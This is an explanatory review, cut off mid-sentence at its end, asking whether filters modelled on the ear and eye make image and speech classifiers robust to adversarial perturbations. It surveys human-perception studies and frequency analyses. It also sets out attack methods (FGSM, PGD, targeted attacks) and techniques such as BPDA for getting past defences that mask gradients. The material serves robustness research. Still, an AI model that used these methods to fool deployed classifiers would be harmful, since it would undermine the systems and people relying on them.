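# Perceptual front ends: do filters modelled on hearing and sight protect AI systems from adversarial perturbations?

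## What is a perceptual front end, and why expect it to help?

A perceptual front end is a processing stage, modelled on a sense organ or an early sensory area of the brain, that transforms a sound wave or a grid of pixels before passing it to a learned network, called the back end. The transformation usually follows fixed rules that training does not change. Early speech recognisers relied heavily on models of the ear, but later ones mostly used simpler inputs and larger networks. Interest in perceptual front ends has returned partly because of a security problem. Tiny, deliberately chosen changes to a picture or a recording can cause a neural network to make serious errors, even though a person notices little or nothing. If the ear and the eye discard whatever misleads the network, a front end modelled on them might discard it too.

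### One front end for sound, one for images

The default input to a modern speech recogniser is the log-mel spectrogram. To compute it, software cuts the recording into short frames, measures the energy at each frequency, adds up that energy within bands that widen towards the high frequencies (the mel scale, itself a rough fit to how people judge pitch), and takes the logarithm. Shah and Raj (2024), in *Revisiting Acoustic Features for Robust ASR*, kept that skeleton and swapped in something closer to the ear. Their "difference of gammatones" feature imitates lateral suppression, the effect by which sound at one frequency weakens the neural response to neighbouring frequencies. They start with a bank of gammatone filters, whose shape approximates the tuning of the inner ear, and make a second bank in which every filter is wider by a factor $\alpha$. Subtracting the wide bank from the narrow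 one,

$$G_d = G_1 - G_\alpha,$$

leaves filters with a positive centre and negative flanks, so energy just beside a filter's own frequency pushes its output down. A rescaling makes the positive part of each filter sum to one, and a cube root replaces the logarithm. Training changes none of this, and it costs no more to compute than the log-mel version.

For images, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, put a "retinal layer" in front of a set of image classifiers. A primate eye resolves fine detail only near the centre of gaze, so the layer blurs each part of the picture according to its distance from the centre, using acuity measurements from the macaque visual system and the geometry of viewer and screen. Elsayed and colleagues used the layer for an attack rather than a defence. They wanted to fool people,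 and added the layer so that the attack would not rely on detail that no eye could pick up.

A perceptual front end differs from three similar techniques. Data augmentation adds altered examples to the training set but leaves inputs unchanged at test time, whereas a front end processes every input the model receives. A denoiser tries to recover the clean signal, which means its designer has some idea of what the noise looks like; a pure front end does not try to estimate the original input. A learned encoder gets its weights from the training data, so it also picks up the fragile regularities in that data. These categories can overlap. For example, one of the older auditory features that Shah and Raj test includes an explicit noise-suppression step.

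### How an attacker builds a perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen by optimisation to make a model err. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the standard account of why small changes are enough. If a linear unit has $n$ inputs and its weights have average magnitude $m$, shifting every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by $\epsilon m n$. No single input changes by more than $\epsilon$, but the change in output grows with $n$, and a photograph has many inputs. The paper argues that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same method to work on them.

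The perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker may make. For a perturbation $\delta$, two measures dominate work on images:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

An $L_\infty$ budget caps the change to any one pixel value, and an $L_2$ budget caps the total change across the image. An $L_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$ permits an $L_2$ change of up to $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of pixel values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255 (four brightness steps out of 255) allows an $L_2$ change of up to about 6.1. This conversion helps in comparing the studies of human vision below, which use both units and have very different budgets.

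Researchers working on sound usually state the budget as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, $20\log_{10}(\lVert x\rVert_2/\lVert\delta\rVert_2)$ for a signal $x$ and perturbation $\delta$. This is an $L_2$ budget that scales with the recording's loudness, and a higher ratio means a quieter perturbation. As a rough guide, Shah and Raj consider an attack at 8.6 dB plainly audible and one at 21.3 dB barely audible, if at all.

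Goodfellow and colleagues also supplied the simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). With model parameters $\theta$, correct label $y$ and loss $L$, the attacker computes

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

This is an untargeted attack, in which any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong answer $t$ in advance and takes a step that reduces the loss for $t$ instead, $x' = x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t))$. FGSM takes only one step. Carlini and Wagner pointed out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that its designers aimed for speed rather than the smallest or most damaging perturbation, so surviving it is weak evidence of robustness.

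Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the attack that most later work uses. It repeats the step with a smaller size $\alpha$ and, after each one, pulls the result back inside the budget:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^k, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $\Pi$ is the projection onto it. For an $L_\infty$ budget, the projection clips each pixel value to within $\epsilon$ of the original. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. They also used adversarial training, in which a network trains on PGD examples generated against it as it learns.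 Their evidence came from small images and from networks with informative gradients. The conjecture doesn't cover a front end that garbles the gradient, and the apparent safety such a front end produces is called gradient masking.

A white-box attacker knows the whole model, front end included, and can compute these gradients exactly. A black-box attacker lacks that access, so they usually build the perturbation on a different model, and it often transfers to the target.

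Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. In practice it is an upper bound, since a better attack can only lower it. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists an adversarially trained ResNet-101 classifier at 71.0% on clean images and 46.5% under a 100-step PGD attack with an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255. Switching to AutoAttack, a standard battery of several attacks, at the same budget lowers the model's accuracy by about four points, to 42.2%.

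For speech, the corresponding measure is the word error rate (WER), which is the number of substitutions, deletions and insertions in the transcript divided by the number of words in the reference. An untargeted attacker tries to raise it. For targeted attacks, Shah and Raj score the transcript against the attacker's chosen phrase, so a low WER in those results means the attack worked.

### Trouble that nobody planned

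Most failures of deployed models involve no attacker. Distribution shift is any difference between training and test inputs that wasn't chosen to cause errors, such as fog, a cheap microphone or an echoing room. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard tool for measuring its effect on vision models. ImageNet-C applies 15 common corruptions from four families (noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts), each at five severities, to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large labelled collection with 1,000 categories. Researchers are supposed to train without these corruptions and then test on them.

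Because fog hides an object more than a change of brightness does, the benchmark divides a model's errors on each corruption $c$ by those of AlexNet, an early deep network:

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},$$

where $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate at severity $s$. The average over all 15, as a percentage, is the mean corruption error. The much stronger ResNet-50 scores 76.7 on it, against AlexNet's 100. On clean images ResNet-50 makes only about 55% as many errors as AlexNet, so a good part of its lead disappears once the pictures get worse.

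Corruption benchmarks measure a model's average accuracy under disturbances chosen without regard to that model. Robust accuracy is its accuracy under the worst disturbances within a size limit, chosen specifically to fool it. A front end can do well on one measure and badly on the other, so a paper that reports "robustness" without saying which it measured is incomplete.

### The case for copying biology

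The argument for a biological front end has three premises:

1. People resist perturbations that fool models.
2. Early sensory processing, in the ear, the eye and the first cortical areas, accounts for part of that resistance.
3. Engineers can copy that part as a filter and put it in front of a model.

Shah and Raj start from the claim that human hearing is generally robust to subtle adversarial distortions, and ask which aspects of it neural networks fail to model. Experiments give mixed support to the intuitive idea that imitating human perception makes networks more robust, and nearly all of them concern sight.

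### Do people resist?

Nobody can compute gradients through a human brain, so Elsayed and colleagues used a transfer attack, in which perturbations made to fool image classifiers are tested on people. They optimised each perturbation jointly against ten classifiers, each behind the retinal layer, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 32 brightness steps out of 255. They then showed the pictures to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed each picture with a burst of high-contrast masks, and asked them to choose between two labels such as cat and dog. As a control, the same people saw pictures with the perturbation flipped upside down, which keeps its statistics but breaks its alignment with the image.

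Viewers made more mistakes on the attacked pictures than on the controls. The difference was clear for cat against dog and for broccoli against cabbage (p < 0.001 for each) and marginal for spider against snake (p = 0.05). In a further condition, both available labels were wrong. For example, viewers might have to choose between "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". They picked the attacker's label more often than chance in all three groups. This result is harder to dismiss as mere damage to the picture, which would not favour one wrong answer over the other.

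However, the perturbation budget was very large. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, convert it to an $L_2$ norm of 48.7 and note that above about 20, an attacker can fool people by pasting the target object into the picture. The viewers also had little time, and people given unlimited time generally still named the original class.

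*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) addressed both complaints. (Its Experiment 1 has the same number of participants, group sizes, class pairs and budget as the 2018 study, so it looks like the same data and should not count as a replication.) In Experiments 2 to 4, with just under 400 participants each, people viewed two versions of a picture side by side for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. The perturbation budgets were 2, 4, 8 and 16 brightness steps. In Experiment 4, neither version was a cat. One was perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards a third class.

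In every experiment, people's choices matched the networks' predictions more often than chance, by roughly 3 to 7 percentage points across the budgets. The effect was statistically reliable even at 2 steps, but tiny. In Experiment 4, people followed the perturbation on 52% of trials at that budget, where chance is 50%, while a network not used to build the perturbations followed it on 85.3%. When people had to name the object in a single perturbed picture, they made few errors even at 16 steps.

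There is some reason to be wary of forced-choice results. Dujmović and colleagues (*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*) found that people and networks agreed only weakly on adversarial images, and that agreement dropped to near chance after controlling for factors such as which answers were available. Experiment 4 partly addresses this concern, since people chose differently between the same two pictures when the question changed. Still, a two-point bias in a forced choice is a much weaker effect than mistaking an omelette for a cat.

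Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) challenge the premise in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They built perturbations with an $L_2$ budget of 30 and showed people the pictures for 200 milliseconds, with no mask and nine possible answers. Perturbations from an ordinary network barely affected people's answers. Those from an adversarially trained network of the same design changed about 90% of human category reports, and when the perturbations targeted a particular category, people reported it 60% of the time, against a chance rate of about 11%. Longer viewing, up to 800 milliseconds, made little difference. A budget of 30 is large enough to make pasting in an object possible, but blending in a real picture of the target category within the same budget had no effect, so the size of the perturbations alone does not explain the result.

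People needed roughly twice the perturbation that a sister network did for the same amount of disruption. That advantage is real but far smaller than the comparison with ordinary networks suggests. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) rightly hedges its claim that networks are nowhere near as robust as human vision, adding "or at least" that the perturbations that fool them do not fool people. Only this weaker claim has good support. To support the stronger one, researchers would have to try to fool people with perturbations designed using a much better model of human vision, and fail. Similar experiments are needed for hearing.

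### Does the early part of the pathway do the work?

If people do resist adversarial perturbations, a front end helps only if some of that resistance arises early in perception. One observation by Elsayed and colleagues suggests that some does. When they rebuilt a dog-like perturbation of a cat picture without the retinal layer, which models the eye's blur, the result looked less like a dog. An attack that ignores the blur apparently uses part of its allowed perturbation on detail that the eye discards. But this was an informal look at a single image, and the attack that took the blur into account got past it.

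Guo and colleagues went into the brain. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway for recognising objects, roughly six anatomical stages in. Their measure was the largest change in a site's response $r_i$ that they could produce within a budget, averaged over images and divided by the site's normal variation $\sigma_i$ across clean pictures:

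$$\tilde{s}_i(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2<\epsilon} |r_i(x) - r_i(x+\delta)|\Big].$$

To find the perturbations, they fitted an artificial network to the recorded responses, ran PGD on that network, showed the resulting pictures to the monkey, and refitted the network to the new recordings. They repeated this over six days.

As the argument for biology would predict, the neural sites were about ten times less sensitive than the corresponding units in a standard network. Contrary to that argument, they were slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. The comparison also understates the neurons' sensitivity, because the attacks on the artificial units were white-box, while those on the neurons relied on an imperfect stand-in. As the stand-in improved between the second day and the sixth, the measured effect of the smallest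 perturbations grew 2.7-fold. The true gap between the neurons and a standard network is therefore at most tenfold and probably less.

The results at the smallest budget are the hardest to reconcile with the case for front ends. An $L_2$ change of 1 is smaller than turning one pixel from black to white (1.73), and people asked to detect perturbations of that size scored 51%, where chance is 50%. Yet such changes altered the responses of neurons deep in the visual pathway. At a budget of 10, Guo and colleagues could perturb pictures from a site's least preferred category so that they drove the site to an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for its most preferred category. The retina and early visual cortex evidently did not filter out these perturbations.

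Guo and colleagues offer two explanations for why perception seems stable when its neurons are so easily perturbed. Primate recognition may not actually be robust, which is consistent with the Gaziv result a year later. Or some error correction may happen across the population of neurons, or in a later area that reads them out. Elsayed and colleagues similarly suggest that feedback and lateral connections protect viewers who have time to look. If either suggestion is right, the protection comes from processing that a front end does not include. However, *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) reports using subtle image changes to impose chosen activity patterns on whole populations in the same area, which counts against population-level correction.

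The data from Guo and colleagues rule out the idea that early vision removes small perturbations, but early processing may still contribute to robustness. They recorded at the end of the pathway, so their data cannot show where along it a perturbation shrinks. Finding out would require repeating the attack while also recording in the retina and the primary visual cortex.

### Does the protection survive copying?

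The best-known attempt to copy early vision is VOneNet, which puts a simulated primary visual cortex in front of an image classifier. People are protected partly because an attacker has to work through a stand-in for the brain. An engineered filter lacks this protection, because a white-box attacker can differentiate through it and everything behind it. Elsayed's retinal layer is fully differentiable, and the attack on human viewers depended on that.

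A gain in robustness doesn't by itself show that a front end has captured what the eye or ear contributes. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched human choices about half the time on the images made with its pair, but the two classifiers in a pair always gave opposite answers, so their average had to be 50%. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that had no part in making the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. So a model can become robust without categorising images as people do, and a front end may raise robust accuracy for a simpler reason, such as blurring the input or adding noise to it.

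## What can a fixed filter remove, and why is noise easier than an attack?

A blur, one of the simplest front ends, is a fixed linear filter that weakens fine detail and keeps coarse shape. How much protection it gives depends on the classifier behind it. If that classifier is also linear, we can calculate the protection in a few lines of algebra, which carry over surprisingly well to deep networks.

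### Why random noise does so little

Take a classifier that computes a score $f(x) = w^\top x + b$ and chooses between two classes by the sign of the score. The size of the score on a clean input is the margin. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $w^\top\delta$, so an attacker with an $L_2$ budget of $r$ does best by pointing $\delta$ straight along $w$ (or straight against it), which moves the score by $r\lVert w\rVert_2$. The distance from the input to the decision boundary is therefore

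$$D = \frac{|f(x)|}{\lVert w\rVert_2}.$$

Random noise of the same length has a random direction, so in $d$ dimensions its component along $w$ has a typical size of $r/\sqrt{d}$, and it moves the score by about $r\lVert w\rVert_2/\sqrt{d}$. The attack moves the score $\sqrt{d}$ times as far, which is about 388 times for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The weights cancel out of this ratio, so it is the same for a badly trained classifier as for a good one.

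*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proved this scaling for linear classifiers. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended it to an attacker who can choose the worst perturbation within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions. That attacker needs a perturbation about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the unrestricted minimum, so blocking 99% of the dimensions makes the necessary perturbation only ten times larger, which may still be too small to see.

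With an $L_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$, the sign-following step of Goodfellow and colleagues moves the score by $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$, where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Choosing each sign by coin flip typically moves the score by $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_2$. The attack's advantage is now $\lVert w\rVert_1/\lVert w\rVert_2$, which depends on the weights. It reaches $\sqrt{d}$ if they all have the same size, is about $0.8\sqrt{d}$ (310 for the image above) if they follow a bell curve, and approaches 1 if a single weight dominates. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, proved that the square-root scaling holds for randomly chosen weights under both kinds of noise in the title.

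### What a filter takes away

Now put a linear filter $F$ in front of a linear back end with weights $v$. The score is

$$v^\top F x + b = (F^\top v)^\top x + b,$$

which is just another linear classifier, with weights $w = F^\top v$ on the raw input. A filter can therefore affect robustness only by changing those weights. If the classifier would have put no weight on the removed frequencies anyway, removing them achieves nothing.

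Suppose a classifier's weights have norm 3 in the band that the filter keeps and norm 4 in the band that it removes. Separate frequency bands are orthogonal, so the full weight vector has norm 5. An input with a clean margin of 10 is therefore 10/5, or 2, from the boundary. The filter reduces the weight norm to 3, but it also removes the second band's contribution to the margin. If that contribution was 3, the margin drops to 7 and the distance rises to 7/3, or about 2.33. If it was 5, the distance falls to 5/3, or about 1.67, and the classifier becomes easier to fool. A contribution of 4 would leave the distance unchanged. In general, a filter helps when it removes a smaller fraction of the margin than of the weight norm.

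These distances assume an attacker who knows about the filter and perturbs only the frequencies it keeps. An attacker who doesn't know will push along the full weight vector, so the filter will remove part of the perturbation. Each unit of perturbation then moves the score by 1.8 instead of 3, and the attack needs a length of 3.89 when the remaining margin is 7, or 2.78 when it is 5. Both figures look like an improvement on 2.0, even though the classifier with a margin of 5 has become weaker. This is a good reason to distrust any test of a front end that uses perturbations computed without it.

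Many real filters weaken a frequency band without deleting it, and a back end trained behind such a filter can increase its own weights to compensate. If the filter is invertible, the back end can even reproduce the original classifier exactly. Training may not find that solution, but then the protection comes from the training procedure, not from information the filter destroyed.

A filter can also help an attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget, even when it doesn't reduce the margin. If the weights are (1, 0, 0) and the filter subtracts the average of the three inputs from each input, the effective weights become (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). Their $L_2$ norm falls, but the sum of their absolute values rises from 1 to 4/3, so the attacker can change the output more with the same budget.

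### Compression, normalisation and thresholds

Front ends modelled on the ear or eye usually include nonlinear steps as well as a linear filter. For a small perturbation, an attacker can replace each nonlinear step with its slope at the current input. The problem is then linear again, with the gradient of the whole chain in place of $w$. The main difference is that this gradient depends on the input.

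Compression changes how sensitive each channel is to perturbations. A logarithm has a slope of $1/u$ at energy $u$, so it protects loud channels and exposes quiet ones. When the energy falls a thousandfold, the logarithm's slope rises a thousandfold, while the slope of the cube root that Shah and Raj use instead rises only a hundredfold. Normalisation, which divides each channel by the total activity around it, cancels changes that scale everything together, such as dimmer lighting. However, it also amplifies faint inputs along with any perturbation in them, and lets an attacker alter a channel through its neighbours.

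Thresholds look more promising because they can remove a small perturbation completely. If a front end rounds each pixel value to the nearest multiple of $q$, a shift of $\epsilon < q$ usually disappears. But if the values are scattered evenly within the rounding intervals, a fraction $\epsilon/q$ of them cross into the next interval and jump by the full $q$, so the average shift is still $\epsilon$. Over a whole picture, an attack on a linear classifier therefore keeps almost all of its effect. The rounding function also has zero slope almost everywhere, so a naive gradient attack gets no useful gradient and the model looks safe.

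Rounding protects more when the values are far from the edges of the rounding intervals, as in scans of handwritten digits, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, found that an adversarially trained digit classifier resisted small perturbations but handled random noise no better than an ordinary one. They attributed this to a departure from linearity. A threshold would produce the same pattern, since it removes small changes and lets large ones through.

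The linear account is a good approximation for some deep networks. Fawzi and colleagues measured the smallest successful perturbation in random $m$-dimensional subspaces of the $d$-dimensional input for four classifiers, including two trained on ImageNet. On average, its ratio to the smallest successful perturbation in any direction was within 10% of $\sqrt{d/m}$, even when $m$ was only a hundredth of $d$. Their proof requires the boundary between any two classes to be nearly flat, and the curvature it tolerates shrinks in proportion to $m/d$, so the guarantee is weakest for purely random noise, where $m = 1$. Among the networks that Ford and colleagues tested, an adversarially trained one departed furthest from the linear prediction, with boundaries further away than its errors in noise implied.

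### Where networks put their weight

Whether a blur helps a real network depends on which frequencies the network is sensitive to. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measured this sensitivity with the Fourier transform of the input gradient, which for a linear classifier is the transform of $w$. They found that the sensitive frequencies varied with the dataset, training method and architecture. Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from the training images, which have most of their power at low and middle frequencies. A filter that helps one model may therefore leave in the frequencies that another is sensitive to.

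Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured how sensitive networks are to each spatial frequency. They added a faint grating of one frequency and fixed $L_2$ norm to every test picture, recorded the error rate, and repeated this across the spectrum to make a heat map. On ImageNet, with a norm of 15.7, an ordinary ResNet-50 was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, and some gratings cut its accuracy below 30%. Adding random noise to the training pictures made the network much less sensitive to high frequencies and slightly more sensitive to the lowest ones. Adversarial training had the same effect on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes.

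PGD perturbations against ordinary networks contain more high-frequency energy than natural pictures do. Several research groups therefore defended models by removing high frequencies, for example with JPEG compression. Yin and colleagues explain that this fails because the network is also sensitive at the frequencies that remain, so an attacker who searches those frequencies will easily find errors.

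*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) confined the search to a low-frequency subspace with 1/64 of the original dimensions and still found near-optimal perturbations. For a random subspace of that size, the square-root rule predicts perturbations eight times larger, so the network must be disproportionately sensitive to low frequencies. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) tested low-frequency perturbations on the top entries in a 2017 defence competition. The defended models were roughly as vulnerable to them as undefended models, although people could see the perturbations at the competition's budget of 16/255. *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses* (2020) instead deleted parts of finished perturbations. Removing only the high band or only the low band was not enough to restore accuracy.

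### Do robust networks rely on coarse detail?

A filter might still help a network learn sturdier features. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) make the best-developed case for this in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*. They began with a network trained to judge how similar pictures are in the way a mouse's primary visual cortex does. On small greyscale pictures, the average perturbation needed to force a chosen wrong answer rose from 1.34 to 3.09 brightness steps out of 255.

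Li and colleagues tested which frequencies each network used by making hybrid pictures with the coarse content of one image and the fine content of another. They measured the cut-off frequency at which the network was equally likely to name either image. The cut-off fell from 0.528 of the maximum frequency in the ordinary network to 0.371 in the mouse-guided one, so the mouse-guided network needed less of the coarse image to name it. A network trained alongside recordings from monkey cortex showed a smaller shift and a smaller gain in robustness.

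Li and colleagues then placed a fixed Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels before a ResNet-18 and trained the network on CIFAR-10. Gradients pass through the blur, so the researchers could attack the blur and network together, and the successful perturbations were still larger than those for ordinary networks. A front end that kept only the 512 strongest principal components of the image also helped.

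These results show a real gain but somewhat overstate it, because the attacks aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class, which takes a larger perturbation than reaching the nearest one. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that a model trained on low-frequency pictures had no resistance to a 20-step PGD attack, while an adversarially trained model that relied on the same band did resist. The two findings are compatible if the blur moves the boundary from, say, one brightness step away to three, which would not protect against an attacker allowed eight brightness steps.

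This evidence best fits the view that robustness depends on how a network uses a frequency band, as well as on which band it uses. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) found that standard models are harmed most by the middle and high frequencies of a perturbation, and adversarially trained models by the low and middle frequencies. Robust networks still have weaknesses, but these are at coarser scales and take larger perturbations to exploit.

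### Should a front end copy the human band?

People recognise objects using a narrow band of spatial frequencies, rather than simply the lowest ones. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, asked 14 people and 76 networks to sort low-contrast greyscale photographs into 16 categories while noise covered one octave (a doubling) of spatial frequency at a time. If noise in a band ruins recognition, the viewer must be using that band. People relied on a band one octave wide, at roughly 28 to 56 cycles per image. The networks used bands 2.3 to 6 octaves wide, so noise that people could ignore still disrupted them.

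Subramanian and colleagues suggest that narrower channels might make networks more robust, but in their own data on adversarial training, stronger training widened the channel while robustness rose. Channel properties accounted for 66% of the variation in robustness among the adversarially trained networks, but that figure comes from fitting three predictors to about ten versions of one architecture.

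In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that could show whether relying on certain spatial frequencies makes a network robust or is only correlated with robustness. They started with networks trained to match activity in successive areas of human visual cortex. Across these networks and their controls, robustness rose with reliance on the human band (a rank correlation of 0.98) and on frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image (0.87). These correlations alone would suggest that a filter tuned to the human band would make an excellent front end.

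They then trained new networks to rely more on each band by scrambling the spatial structure outside it in 30% or 50% of the training pictures. Pushing networks towards the human band made them less robust, and a stronger push reduced robustness further. Pushing them towards low frequencies gave modest gains at best, even though it shifted their frequency use much more than the brain-matched training had. Doing both at once left them less robust than the baseline. Shao and colleagues conclude that the change in frequency use is probably a by-product of learning more brain-like representations and not the main source of robustness.

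The experiment changed the training pictures but didn't filter the inputs at test time, so it doesn't rule out every band-pass front end, though it does undercut the usual argument for building one. The result is unsurprising in the linear account, because training a classifier to use a frequency band does nothing to keep its weights in that band small.

### Errors in noise and errors under attack

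The algebra that separates noise from attacks also ties them together. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each input value of a linear classifier, and the score wobbles by $\sigma\lVert w\rVert_2$. The error rate $\mu$ is the probability that the wobble exceeds the margin, which is $\Phi(-D/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Turning this round gives the relation that Ford and colleagues tested:

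$$D = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

A 1% error rate at $\sigma = 0.1$ implies a decision boundary only 0.23 away. On a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 values, the noise has a length of about 5.5, over 20 times that distance. Ford and colleagues found that deep networks follow the formula closely. In one ImageNet example, noise of length 31 caused a photograph to be classified as a "miniature poodle" once in a thousand tries. The formula predicts an adversarial perturbation of length 0.246, and PGD found one of length 0.189.

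They also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for any classifier. For noisy copies of a picture, the median distance to the nearest error cannot exceed $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the error rate in noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. For a typical noisy copy at $\sigma = 0.1$ to be safe against every perturbation of length 1, the error rate would have to be below about $10^{-23}$. Adding a filter does not remove this limit, because the filter is part of the classifier.

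The link is much weaker for corruptions other than noise. Yin and colleagues trained ResNet-50 models behind fixed filters and tested them on 12 of the ImageNet-C corruptions. Their low-pass filter kept only about 4% of the spatial frequencies, and their high-pass filter removed a narrow band of the lowest frequencies.

| ImageNet test accuracy (Yin and colleagues) | No filter | Low-pass | High-pass |
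|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 76.2% | 70.8% | 75.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 49.0% | 39.8% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 41.9% | 60.0% | 34.6% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 40.3% | 64.6% |
| Contrast | 44.5% | 34.7% | 49.1% |
| Average of 12 corruptions | 50.9% | 52.4% | 47.9% |

The low-pass filter tends to work well against blur but poorly against fog. Fog and loss of contrast change the coarse content of a picture, which is all the network has left once the filter removes the fine detail. On average the filter raises accuracy by 1.5 points on corrupted pictures but lowers it by 5.4 on clean ones. Li and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they varied the width of their blur, with both too little and too much lowering accuracy on corrupted pictures. *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition* (2022) reports that biologically inspired models use a mixture of low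 and middle frequencies, and suggests that this is why they perform better than adversarially trained models under fog and loss of contrast.

Frequency does not explain everything, even here. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency content as fog, its accuracy in the heaviest real fog fell from 74% to 46%. Fog has a spatial structure that a frequency spectrum does not capture. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) found that noise inside a network protected it against attacks about as well when the noise was shaped by the network's responses to Gaussian noise as when it was shaped by attacks. Robustness to other changes, such as rotation and motion blur, mostly did not transfer from one to another.

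Ford and colleagues use the connection between noise and attacks as a practical test of defences. They measured accuracy in Gaussian noise for a set of published image defences that better attacks had already broken, including JPEG compression, coarser pixel values and random resizing. None did better than an undefended model. A defence that really increases the distance to the boundary should usually improve accuracy in noise too, and because noise doesn't rely on gradients, a front end can't improve this result just by obscuring them. The digit classifier is a known exception, so failing the test suggests that a defence doesn't work but doesn't prove it. Passing proves even less, because training on noise improved accuracy in noise much more than it moved the boundary.

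## How can one tell a front end that stops attacks from one that hides the gradient?

A gradient attack on a front end can fail because no damaging perturbation exists within the budget, or because one exists but the gradient doesn't lead to it, which is called gradient masking. Robust accuracy under PGD looks the same in both cases, so evaluators need other tests to tell them apart.

Write $g$ for the front end, $h$ for the back end and $L$ for the loss. By the chain rule, the attacker's gradient is

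$$\nabla_x L\big(h(g(x)), y\big) = J_g(x)^\top\, \nabla_z L\big(h(z), y\big)\Big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

The Jacobian $J_g$ measures how much each output of the front end changes with each input. The other factor comes from the back end, an ordinary network trained by gradient descent, so it is usually informative, but the product is still useless if $J_g$ is.

### How a front end spoils the gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can hide the gradient. One is to include steps with no useful derivative, such as rounding, thresholds and JPEG compression.

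A gradient may also be a poor guide for an attack if the front end adds fresh noise or picks a new crop each time it runs, because the gradient computed from one draw may not hold for the next. VOneNet adds noise to its simulated cortex, so any attack on it has to account for that randomness.

The third cause is long or saturating computation. A simulated neuron may run for hundreds of time steps, so its Jacobian is a product of hundreds of factors. For example, 600 factors of 0.95 multiply to about $4 \times 10^{-14}$, and 600 factors of 1.05 multiply to about $5 \times 10^{12}$. A saturating unit, whose output levels off for strong inputs, contributes factors close to zero. The derivative exists in all these cases, but rounding errors may swamp it.

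### How evaluators recover it

For steps without a derivative, Athalye and colleagues run the real front end forwards and substitute the derivative of a similar, smooth function on the way back. They call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Many defences change the image only slightly, so $g(x) \approx x$ and the identity function will do as the stand-in:

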